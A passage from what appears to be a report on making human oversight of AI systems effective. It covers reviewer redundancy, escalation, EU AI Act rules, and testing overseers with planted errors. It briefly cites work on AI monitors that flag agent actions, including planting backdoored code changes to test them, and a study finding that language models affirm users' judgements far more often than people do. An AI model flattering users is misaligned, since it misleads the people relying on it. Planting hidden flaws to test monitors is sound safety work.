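At about 37%, the pair does no better than one person working alone at full effort, and it costs twice as much. At 35%, it does worse. Both reviewers would have to lose well over a third of their effectiveness before the second added nothing, so if both relax moderately, they lose much of the benefit but not all of it.

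The political scientist Scott Sagan calculated that larger groups can catch fewer faults than smaller ones if each extra person makes everyone less reliable. If a reviewer working alone catches 60% of faults, and each added reviewer lowers everyone's individual rate by 15 percentage points, two reviewers catch 70% between them, three catch 66% and four catch 48%.

Adding a second reviewer also increases false alarms if either reviewer can reject an output. If each wrongly rejects 5% of sound outputs, the pair rejects almost 10%.

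The formula assumes that the two reviewers miss faults independently of each other. This assumption fails when they share a display or had the same training, even if both work as hard as they can. Suppose 30 of every 100 faults don't show on the screen that both reviewers use. A reviewer who catches 60 faults is catching 86% of the 70 visible ones. If the second reviewer catches 86% of the remaining ten visible faults, the total rises to about 69, instead of the 84 that the formula gives. Adding more reviewers who use the same screen could never raise it above 70. Shared training has the same effect if the vendor's course taught both radiologists that the tool is reliable on a type of scan where it isn't.

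*Reasoning about the Reliability* discusses this problem in safety systems that run two differently designed programs side by side. Experiments have shown that such programs cannot be assumed to fail independently. If each fails once in a thousand demands, it would be wrong to claim that both will fail together only once in a million.

A hospital can make two readers more independent by giving them different information or different training. For example, one could read the scan before seeing the tool's flags, and the other could start from the flags and compare the scan with the patient's earlier images.

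### Do people check less when someone else is checking?

Psychologists call it social loafing when people make less effort in a group than they would alone. Experiments have found mixed evidence on whether it happens in oversight.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) compared crews of two with people working alone on a simulated flight task. Skitka's report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which 144 students took part, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. As in the earlier experiment with 80 students, an automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did not differ significantly from individuals on either count.

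Training students about these two kinds of error helped more than having them work with another person. Students with this training followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no significant difference.

But the second crew member was a weak safeguard. Only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through while watching the gauges. Skitka also didn't record how often each person looked at the gauges, so the pairs may have failed because they relaxed or because they were busy.

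*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, reports a 2016 experiment that measured how much people check an automated system when they believe someone else is checking it too. Thirty-six people ran a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to verify 144 decisions by an automated controller, which they could do by opening the underlying data. Half believed that a partner was verifying the same decisions and that only the team's result would count. They fully checked 85 decisions on average, while people working alone fully checked 112. Over time, people working alone checked slightly more, and people with a partner slightly less.

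Together, the two partners covered 125 of the 144 decisions, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Two people who each checked 112 decisions independently would have covered about 137, so the pairs lost roughly half of the gain predicted by the formula. The controller never made a mistake in this experiment, so the results don't show how many faults the missing checks would have let through.

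A later study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), did include failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected feedback only on the team's performance found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. People in pairs who expected feedback on their individual performance checked about as much as people working alone, and a second person did improve their combined results.

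By the formula, a 25% loss cancels the benefit of a second person only if people working alone catch nearly nine failures in ten. Someone who catches 60% alone would catch 45% when paired, and the two people together would still catch 70% if their misses were independent. So in the 2018 study, either the solo workers were very good, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the groups were too small for a modest gain to show. An organisation whose reviewers miss many faults has more to gain from adding a second reviewer.

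The partner can also be a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others received boards where a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then the robot missed five defects. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, and students working alone found 4.2.

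Both groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same area of it. They also rated their effort and sense of responsibility similarly. The researchers suspect that students in the robot group kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a manager who measures how long reviewers look at each case would not notice the decline.

People tend to miss rare faults, and that alone could explain the gap, without any effect of shared responsibility. Students working alone had 96 defects to find, whereas those in the robot group had nothing new to find until the last quarter of the session.

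*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) provides the best evidence in favour of a second reviewer. Participants searched simulated X-ray images for a rare target, the letter E, alone or as the first or second inspector in a team. In one experiment, the second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks. In the other, they saw scripted marks that supposedly came from the first inspector. These marks were complete until the last quarter of the session, when they stopped.

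| Average targets found, out of 9 | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden (whole session) | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Marks visible (last quarter) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

With hidden marks, pairs found 71% of the targets and solo inspectors found 40%. The formula predicts 64% for two independent people who each find 40%, so there was no sign of loafing. The pairs also raised more false alarms (3 per session, against 1.6 for solo inspectors), but both figures are small for 320 images. With visible marks, second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9) and raised far fewer false alarms. They seem to have set a higher threshold for adding their own marks. These pairs still did much better than people working alone.

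Cymek attributes the difference from the chemical plant to the fact that these inspectors had only one task. Someone with three jobs can gain time for the other two by trusting a partner with the shared one. The quality of the partner's work matters too. In earlier experiments that Cymek reviews, people who checked second checked less when they could see that the first person was highly reliable, but not when they couldn't see that person's results.

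Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratory sessions of an hour or two, often with students. Studies of breast cancer screening, where two radiologists commonly read the same images, are also inconclusive. According to Cymek, some found that a second reader detected slightly more cancers, one found no difference, and one found that extra false alarms outweighed the gain. A hospital that wants a second reader for its CT tool would do best to initially hide the first reader's findings from the second, give each reader individual feedback, and keep both free of other work.

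### A hiring system with several overseers

Gaube and colleagues documented a hiring case in which an AI system evaluates job interviews. Applicants record video answers, the system transcribes them, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's suitability from 0 to 100%. Bad audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score.

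The case description assigns the work as follows.

| Overseer | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Audio quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and judge the applicant independently |
| Technician | Error rates and fairness measures across many applicants | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance officers | Whether reported problems are fairness issues | Warn the others, stop the scoring or suggest solutions |

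In this arrangement, someone watches every level and everyone reports to everyone else. When the team wrote down the roles and decision thresholds, it still found a risk of diffusion of responsibility between two formally designated overseers. Gaube and colleagues don't say which two. The technician and a compliance officer are plausible candidates, because both can stop the scoring and the description doesn't specify when either of them must.

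Suppose the hiring manager reports that three applicants with strong accents received very low scores. The technician sees that the overall error rate is still within its limits and leaves fairness to the compliance officer, who waits for the technician to confirm a technical fault. Both have read the report and acted reasonably within their roles, but the system keeps scoring applicants.

The instructions make this more likely. They tell all overseers to intervene according to their training, duties and discretion, and to document decisions by reporting to the other layers. Overseers who report a problem then feel they have done their duty, though they have only passed the problem on. The hiring manager has another reason to do no more than report, because they must also fill posts quickly.

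Gaube and colleagues conclude that such roles need clearer definitions and accountability. For example, the company could make one person responsible for each decision. The technician would have to stop the scoring on the same day if transcription errors for any group of applicants exceeded a set limit, and only the compliance officer could restart it. Srinivasan and colleagues found in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026) that naming a safety lead helped teams of AI agents act more safely, but they did not study people.

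A company can run such an exercise cheaply before the system rejects anyone, but Gaube and colleagues did not test whether clearer roles make overseers act sooner.

### Handing over a shift and passing on a warning

An organisation loses situation awareness at every change of shift unless the person who built it up passes it on. If a radiologist grows suspicious of the CT tool over eight hours and goes home without mentioning it, the next one starts with an ordinary level of trust. A good handover covers such suspicions as well as the unfinished scans.

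| What to pass on | What the night radiologist might say |
|---|---|
| The state of the system | The tool is running, but we have stopped using it for the second scanner |
| Open doubts | It has raised four false flags since midnight, all in patients who had recent surgery |
| Unfinished interventions | I corrected two reports, and the emergency doctors have confirmed only one |
| Warnings without an answer | I wrote to the safety officer at 5:10; if there is no reply by 8:00, call the deputy |
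| Who is responsible | You take over at 7:30 |

The open doubts are the easiest to leave out, because nothing has gone wrong yet and the outgoing radiologist may not want to seem alarmist, but the next person will struggle most to reconstruct them. Having the incoming radiologist repeat the main points shows whether they understood them. Setting a time for the transfer prevents a quarter of an hour in which each thinks the other is watching.

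Escalation means passing a decision to someone with more authority or knowledge. Each extra step makes success less likely, unlike adding a second reviewer, because the warning has to get through every step. If the radiologist's warning must go through a senior colleague and then the safety officer to reach the clinical lead, and each of the three transfers succeeds 80% of the time, it reaches the lead in only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of cases. Letting the radiologist call the lead directly would raise this to 80%. The lead would then receive more unfounded warnings, which is a reason to reserve direct calls for urgent cases.

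An escalation procedure also needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers. Without one, an unanswered call leaves the system running, just as a decision not to intervene would. The hospital could give the clinical lead 20 minutes to respond and the deputy another 10, after which the radiologist on duty may suspend the tool without further permission.

The best default when nobody responds depends on which mistake does more harm. A faulty CT tool does far more harm than a needless suspension, so the default should be to suspend the tool. In air traffic control, the default should be to switch to the backup system. For an AI agent that is about to delete files, the safe default is to wait.

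### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires redundancy in remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces from a distance. According to the text on Bluenote Logic, a website about the Act, an organisation may not act on an identification by such a system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Like the rest of Article 14, the rule will apply to these systems from December 2027.

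The rule covers only systems that identify people remotely. The European Commission gives the example of a system that compares a security camera picture with a database to identify someone without that person's active involvement. A camera at a stadium entrance that checks for banned visitors doesn't count as remote, because people have to step in front of it. A system that only confirms a person is who they say they are doesn't count either.

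Both people must confirm the match, so either can block it. If each catches 60% of false matches and they work independently, the pair blocks 84%. If each also wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, the pair rejects 19%. This trade-off favours the person in the picture, which is sensible when a false match could lead to an arrest.

Requiring officers to verify a match "separately" supports independent judgment but does not guarantee it. Two officers in different rooms can still see the same blurred image, suggested name and confidence score. If the second officer knows that the first has confirmed the match, the second check may become a formality. The deployer could hide the first verdict from the second officer and show each officer several candidates without the system's ranking.

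The two-person rule also has a large exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* reported that a draft of the Act had extended this exemption. The exemption may be reasonable when the police are searching for an armed attacker and have no time for a second check. But a false match in police or border work can deprive someone of their liberty, so a blanket exemption would remove the safeguard where people need it most.

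Article 14(5) also divides oversight between organisations. The provider's oversight measures must ensure that nobody acts on an unconfirmed match, but the deployer employs the two people. A vendor might supply two confirmation buttons and assume that the police force has two trained officers to press them. The force might assume that software with two buttons meets the law even if one officer presses both.

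The CT tool has a similar gap. The vendor knows the training data and hears from many hospitals but doesn't see this hospital's scans, while the hospital may not know that the latest update changed how the tool handles them. The duty to report risks to the provider helps only once somebody at the hospital has recognised a risk. A contract could close part of the gap by requiring the vendor to announce each update in advance and naming the person at the hospital who must test it.

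### Matching accountability to control

*Taming artificial intelligence* (Grote, Parker and Crowston, 2026) offers a theory of how developers, users and managers should share these duties. It defines control as the ability to understand, predict and influence a system, and accountability as having to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The theory holds that the same people should have both, because control enables them to prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do so.

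Someone may be accountable for a system without controlling it, like the overseers whom Elish compared to crumple zones, or may control it without being accountable. The two problems often arise together, when people who control a system pass the accountability to people who don't.

Who has control over an AI system depends on how complex the system is and how much it keeps changing as it learns. Grote and colleagues therefore shift accountability away from the user as systems become harder to understand.

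| The system | Who can still control it | Who should answer for the results |
|---|---|---|
| Simple enough for users to understand and correct | Users, with the means that developers give them | Users; developers answer for whether the system works properly |
| Too complex for users | Developers, for instance by freezing it once it is accurate enough | Developers |
| Hard even for developers to predict | Developers in part, for instance by limiting the conditions in which it may run | Developers, or senior managers who push them beyond what they can control |

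For the CT tool, this means a hospital shouldn't hold a radiologist responsible for a pattern of errors that nobody could see in individual scans. It can still hold the radiologist responsible for reading each scan.

Grote and colleagues recommend that the parties negotiate this allocation throughout the system's life because its capabilities and uses change. At one company they describe, data scientists developing an AI hiring tool needed employees' performance records, but managers and staff objected to supplying them. The human resources team mediated, explained the legal and ethical limits to the data scientists, and introduced a common standard for evaluating staff. No group could have settled the matter alone because each controlled something the others needed.

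The theory explains well why a formal division of duties can fail, but its remedy is also risky. Grote and colleagues favour decentralised arrangements in which the parties share control and are jointly accountable for all decisions. But in the chemical plant experiments, people who were accountable only for a joint result checked less. Grote and colleagues recognise the danger of free riders and expect the parties to overcome it through a shared understanding that pure self-interest leaves everyone worse off, but they do not test this. It seems safer for the parties to decide together how to allocate duties, and then give each duty to a named person.

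### Colleagues who talk to each other

Even a perfect allocation of duties doesn't address how overseers gain their knowledge. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on the relationship between one person and a machine. Drawing on research into radiology, policing and other fields, Banks holds that professionals produce and renew their expertise by working with others. The relationships that matter include those among the professionals who use an AI system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect.

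Banks expects AI to weaken the first of these. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan might once have asked the colleague at the next desk. A precise-looking probability from the CT tool may remove the doubt that would have prompted the question. Chatbots could make this worse by being agreeable. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. Someone who gets used to this approval may become less willing to hear criticism from a colleague.

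Users and developers have to inform each other. Users can collect and correct data, help monitor the system and explain what its outputs mean in practice, so they notice problems that a developer would miss. This contact also matters because, according to Banks, oversight by professional users alone has repeatedly failed to prevent bias, so some corrections have to happen earlier, in the design.

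This is an opinion piece, and its main prediction about colleagues still needs testing. The study of agreeable chatbots did not measure whether professionals consult each other less or catch fewer errors. Researchers could count how often radiologists ask for a second opinion before and after a hospital introduces an AI tool, and check whether the cases they stop discussing are the ones they get wrong.

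If Banks is right, overseers need to talk to each other, but by the redundancy calculation, they are more reliable when they work separately. A hospital can do both by having two radiologists read a scan separately and record their findings before they compare them. They should discuss the scans they disagreed on and some of those they agreed on, because two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

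## How the five elements combine and how to test them

An average score across the five elements of oversight capability can hide a serious weakness in one of them. Suppose a hospital's radiologists score 90 out of 100 for skills, situation awareness, willingness and coordination, but only 20 for authority, because the records system reverses four out of five of their corrections to the CT tool's findings. Their average is a respectable 76, but at least 80% of the tool's errors still reach the emergency doctors.

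### Why the elements multiply

The average misleads because a correction has to get through several steps. Suppose the tool misses a bleed. Someone must be responsible for that scan (coordination) and notice that the tool has passed over an odd-looking region (situation awareness). That person must recognise the region as a bleed and know how to correct the report (skills), decide to correct it (willingness) and have the correction take effect (authority). Each step matters only if the earlier ones succeeded, so the chance of success is a product of conditional probabilities:

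P(success) = P(C) × P(S | C) × P(K | C, S) × P(W | C, S, K) × P(A | C, S, K, W)

C stands for coordination, S for situation awareness, K for skills, W for willingness and A for authority. The vertical bar means "given", so P(S | C) is the chance that the overseer notices the region, given that someone is responsible for the scan.

If all five factors are 90%, the chance of success is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so an overseer who is good in every respect still lets through about two errors in five. If one factor is 20%, the chance of success is at most 20%, even if the other four are perfect, and 13% if they are 90%. In the 13% case, raising the weak factor to 40% would double the chance of success to 26%, whereas raising one of the strong factors to 100% would add only about 1.5 percentage points.

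Multiplying the five elements makes each one necessary, but one person need not supply them all. A radiologist who can't suspend the tool can phone someone who can. If one person oversees a system alone, coordination counts as 100% because there is nobody to coordinate with. The formula also assumes that a workable intervention exists, since without one even people who score 100% on every element can't succeed.

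### Where the product goes wrong

Suppose the hospital tests each element separately and finds each one present 90% of the time. Multiplying the results gives a success rate of 59%, but this is right only if the failures are unrelated. The actual rate could be anywhere from 50%, if no two elements ever fail together, to 90%, if all five always fail together. The hospital can't tell from separate tests where in that range it falls. However the failures overlap, the overseer can't succeed more often than the scarcest necessary element is present.

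Failures of different elements probably coincide. In the overview by Sterz and colleagues of what helps and hinders oversight, exhaustion weakens three of their four conditions, and time pressure weakens two. When failures coincide, the average success rate is higher than if they were independent, but the harm is concentrated. If an exhausted radiologist misses every AI error on one night shift in ten, and catches every error on the others, the success rate is 90% overall and zero for the patients who arrive on that shift.

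The elements also affect one another. People who can't intervene effectively have little reason to look for faults. Suppose caseworkers at a benefits office learn that only half of their rejections of an AI system's output take effect, and so they notice only 60% of its errors. With these two factors alone, they could correct 30% of the errors. If the office made 90% of rejections take effect and nothing else changed, they could correct 54%. But if they then found checking worthwhile and noticed 80% of the errors, they could correct 72%.

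Skills similarly reduce the effort that situation awareness takes, since a radiologist who knows that the tool performs worse on scans taken after surgery can concentrate on those scans. Other improvements partly offset their own benefits, as when adding a second reviewer leads the first to check less.

An element can also be present but go unused. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system advised them, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0% over four blocks of ten recordings. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate, but only 52% of their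 final answers in the last block were right. A test of unaided skill would not have revealed this problem.

The formula treats each element as either present or absent in a given case, but Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. Effectiveness can vary by degree and still require all four of their conditions, as they claim, if each condition has a minimum level that depends on the context. They read Article 14(1) of the AI Act as setting such a minimum for effectiveness as a whole. The product can be used to estimate that a hospital corrects 59% of errors, but not to determine whether 59% is enough.

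### Testing with planted errors

Testers can measure how well all five elements work together by planting errors and seeing what happens to them. Overseers' own estimates of their performance are unreliable because people who miss faults are often confident.

1. They choose the faults, including subtle ones and cases where the system has left something out.
2. They mix the faulty outputs with sound ones. For the CT tool, they can use old scans with confirmed diagnoses and have the software withdraw them before any report reaches a doctor.
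3. They tell overseers that tests take place, but not when, and let them work as usual.
4. They record whether the overseer intervened on each output, how long it took and whether the intervention took effect.
5. They count the hits and the false alarms.
6. They show overseers both counts, along with the cases behind them.

In the fifth step, someone also has to verify the outputs that testers didn't tamper with. If testers assume these are all correct, a radiologist who finds a real error in one will be wrongly marked as raising a false alarm.

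Suppose a radiologist catches 12 of 20 planted errors and wrongly rejects 10 of 200 sound outputs. The hit rate H is 60% and the false-alarm rate F is 5%. Signal detection theory turns these two rates into a measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and a measure of the threshold, c. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

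The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal distribution. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher proportions and negative for lower ones. Here z(60%) is 0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.9, and c is about 0.70. An overseer who rejects faulty and sound outputs equally often has a d′ of zero. A positive c means the overseer needs fairly strong evidence before intervening. Unlike the intervention threshold, which is a probability, c measures only the strength of the evidence.

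*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) recommends this approach because it separates how well people detect errors from how readily they report them. The table compares the radiologist with three invented colleagues.

| Overseer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.70 |
| Similar detection, lower threshold | 83% | 17% | 1.9 | 0.00 |
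| Similar detection, higher threshold | 30% | 1% | 1.8 | 1.43 |
| Poor detection, similar threshold | 30% | 20% | 0.3 | 0.68 |

The last two colleagues catch equally few errors but need different help. One can tell faulty outputs from sound ones but holds back, perhaps because every override leads to an argument. The other can hardly tell them apart and needs training, a better display or more time. Urging the second colleague to intervene more often would mainly produce false alarms.

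Benk and Miller's experiment shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure. They had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, most with help from an AI system. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs, but people who received the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Participants' knowledge of the task predicted their sensitivity but not this threshold. The experiment is better evidence for the method than for any claim about professional overseers, because the participants were lay people solving word puzzles and their threshold was for accepting a theme, not for overruling the AI.

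The formula for d′ makes the simplifying assumption that the evidence from faulty and sound cases follows two normal distributions of equal width, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains. The formula fails if an overseer catches every planted error or raises no false alarms, because z is then infinite. Testers usually add a small correction to the counts to avoid this.

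Chance is a bigger problem. If a radiologist catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval on the hit rate runs from about 36% to 81%. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, d′ could be from 1.3 to 2.5, so a colleague who catches 16 of 20 may be no better. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either way takes about 100 planted errors, or 100 shifts at one per shift. A department can reach that number by pooling its radiologists' results, but it then learns little about any one of them.

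Counting overrides takes less work, but the count is hard to interpret. The radiologist in the example made 22 overrides in 220 outputs, a rate of 10%. That rate looks almost perfect because 9% of the outputs were faulty, but the radiologist missed eight errors and overturned ten sound results.

A lack of overrides is also ambiguous. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) notes that it may mean the system is excellent or that people rely on it too much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, goes further and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. Whether that follows depends on the error rate and the number of outputs reviewed. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that 50 outputs contain no errors, so a careful reviewer may have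 had nothing to override. For 500 outputs the chance is below 1%, so a reviewer with no overrides has probably missed errors.

### A test for each element

If a planted error gets through, testers know that at least one of the five elements failed, but not which one. To find out, they have to test one element while making the others as easy as possible to meet.

To test authority, the hospital should have the person on duty use the real stop control. One method listed in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) for verifying the Act's requirements is to confirm that an operator can take control at any time during operation. A drill on a weekday afternoon with the vendor's engineer present doesn't confirm this, so the hospital should also run one on a Sunday night, with extra staff standing by, and check that the tool stops, the scans return to the ordinary worklist and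 nothing switches the tool back on. Where a halt would be dangerous, as in air traffic control, staff can practise switching to the backup in a simulator.

A drill can't test protection from reprisal, because everyone knows that management ordered the drill. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) includes a formal mechanism that lets operators halt an entire system without adverse consequences. To test whether this protection works in practice, an auditor could find the people who stopped a system needlessly in the past two years and check what happened to their appraisals, shifts and contracts.

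To test skills, testers can simulate faults and tell the overseer that some outputs are wrong. They allow plenty of time and don't penalize false alarms, so that attention and willingness matter less. The overseer must find the faults and carry out the response, including working without the system. If a radiologist catches 85% of the faults under these conditions but only 60% of similar ones in ordinary work, more training in reading scans is unlikely to close the gap.

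To test situation awareness, testers can freeze the task and ask participants what the system is doing, as in Endsley's method. They must word the questions carefully. After the heart-sound experiment, 12.5% of participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, compared with 37.5% when the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system. The question may have prompted some people to reconsider what they had heard, and they would not get that prompt during a real malfunction.

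For willingness, testers compare what people privately think with what they do. Two measurements aren't enough, because a person who abandons a correct judgment may have been afraid to act on it or may have changed their mind. Testers need three:

| Measurement | What a change from the previous row suggests |
|---|---|
| Private judgment before seeing the AI's output | |
| Private judgment after seeing it, with no consequences attached | The AI's output changed the person's mind |
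| What the person does in the real workflow | The person held back despite knowing better, or lacked the authority to act |

Schlicker and colleagues recorded participants' judgments before the AI's advice and their final answers after it. Participants faced no penalty for overruling the AI, so unwillingness probably does not explain the worse final answers. The researchers suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system. Physicians' confidence in their unaided answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Making people commit to an answer first, a common recommendation, did not improve their final performance in this experiment.

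The hospital can test coordination with an unannounced escalation exercise. At three in the morning, a tester gives the radiologist on duty a realistic pattern of false flags and follows the radiologist's warning until someone with the power to suspend the tool responds. One senior person must know about the exercise so that they can end it at once if a real emergency arises.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) offers a way to time such exercises at companies where AI systems monitor AI agents and pass suspicious actions to people. It divides the delay into the time from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. If these take two minutes, nine hours, and twenty minutes respectively, the company needs more reviewers or fewer flags, because a faster monitor would save at most two minutes.

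The paper also proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measuring the share that both the monitors and the people miss. It reports that nobody has publicly shared a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's planted-command study used hired testers, not the staff who review flagged actions, so it doesn't fill this gap.

### Why a good result may not last

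People behave differently when they know they are being tested. Keeping the timing secret helps, but overseers who have just learned about the programme may be unusually careful for a few weeks. Testers can check for this by comparing early results with those from six months later.

Planting errors also makes people better at finding errors, because errors become less rare. If the CT tool is wrong on one scan in 100, a shift of 60 scans contains an average of 0.6 errors. Adding one planted error raises the share of scans with errors from 1% to 2.6%. The improvement can be useful, and the EDPS lists planted anomalies as a way to keep operators attentive. But the measured hit rate applies only while the planting continues, so a hospital that tests for a month and stops can't assume that its radiologists still catch as large a share of errors.

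The choice of errors also limits what a test can show. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven that none of them found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not test human reviewers, but a set of errors with few omissions could make any reviewer look better. Litvak also doesn't know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, and did not count false positives.

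Testing for an entirely new kind of fault is harder still, because nobody can plant a fault they haven't thought of. Testers can keep some types of fault out of training and use them only in tests, which shows how well overseers cope with unfamiliar faults. One person in the department could also invent new faults each quarter without telling the trainers.

For some faults, people disagree about whether the output is wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's standard, but it is unclear whether the employer's overseer has to accept that standard. If the overseer approves the list, the standard used determines whether that counts as missing a fault or correctly accepting a sound output. Testers therefore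 have to choose a standard of fairness before they can count hits and misses, and the hit rate will depend on their choice.

### Who decides what counts as a pass

Testers still need a pass mark. A hospital could base one on the harm it will accept. If the tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 scans and the hospital will tolerate ten uncorrected ones, its radiologists must catch 80%. The radiologist who caught 12 of 20 might just meet that standard, since the confidence interval extends to 81%. With only 20 planted errors, a radiologist would have to catch all of them to demonstrate a hit rate of at least 80%, because the interval for 19 would start at 75%.

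How many uncorrected errors to tolerate is a value judgment. A group of lawyers concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight is also a value judgment, according to *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on the 2025 seminar that the five elements come from.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two other standards. Oversight succeeds if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. While the AI was 90% accurate, physicians using it reached only 81%, so they failed the first standard. In the later blocks, when the AI was failing, they did better than the AI and met the first standard, but they did worse than physicians working unaided and so failed the second. A hospital that mainly fears a sudden malfunction should insist on the second standard, while one that adopted the tool because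 it outperforms its doctors will care more about the first.

Regulators face the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, Langer, Lazar and Baum compare two ways of testing compliance with Article 14. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that overseers have had training, but may approve oversight that doesn't work. Researchers can instead observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs. This provides real evidence, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat either kind of test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using a checklist first and adding an empirical test where the answers are unclear.

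That order has a weakness, because a checklist can give a clear but wrong answer. A hospital may truthfully tick every training box while its radiologists miss half the planted errors. For systems that can cause serious harm, it seems safer to run at least a small empirical test whatever the checklist shows.

The EDPS checklist, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, partly combines the two approaches, as many of its items require measurement. Besides planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, institutions should periodically test how operators decide without the system, record how often operators disagree with one another, and audit a sample of decisions, for example 10%. They should also review their oversight procedures whenever the system changes and have a documented way to settle disagreements, including those between a person and a high-confidence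 system output.

The checklist has no pass marks, however, and the EDPS states that it is not a formal compliance tool. Its examples of performance indicators include the error-detection rate and the frequency of overrides, but not the false-alarm rate. Without that rate, an institution can't tell whether reviewers are good at detecting errors or are rejecting outputs indiscriminately. The EDPS does set a useful limit on the role of oversight by treating a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm as unfit for use until someone has fixed it.

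Before legislators adopted the EU's AI Act, The Parliament Magazine published a proposal to require randomised trials of human oversight in the official assessment of high-risk systems. The proposal would have banned introducing a system in its tested form if overseers could not prevent its biases. Article 14 as adopted contains no such requirement, so much depends on technical standards.

Those standards are still drafts. The European standards bodies are working on prEN 18229-3, which, according to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October. An international draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), applies to all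 types of organisations and was open for comment until 16 February 2026. Its title describes it as guidance, so organisations do not have to follow it.

The European draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may help the CT tool's vendor more than the hospital. The vendor can supply a working stop control and a clear display, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads per shift, who answers the phone at night and what happens to someone who raises a false alarm.

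Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available. A hospital can guard against this by writing down, before the first test, its pass mark, how many errors it will plant and what it will do if radiologists fall short.

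## The argument that human overseers give false assurance

Some researchers expect most human overseers to fail tests of how well they oversee AI systems. They argue that appointing them anyway can be worse than having no overseer, because officials and the public then trust systems that nobody is effectively checking. A hospital that sets a pass mark for its radiologists also has to decide what to do if they can't reach it.

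### Green's case against relying on overseers

The best-known version of this argument is by Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions by an algorithm alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others demand that human involvement be meaningful. The argument runs as follows:

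1. People cannot reliably perform the oversight that these policies ask of them.
2. The policies rest on the assumption that they can.
3. So the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for harm onto operators.

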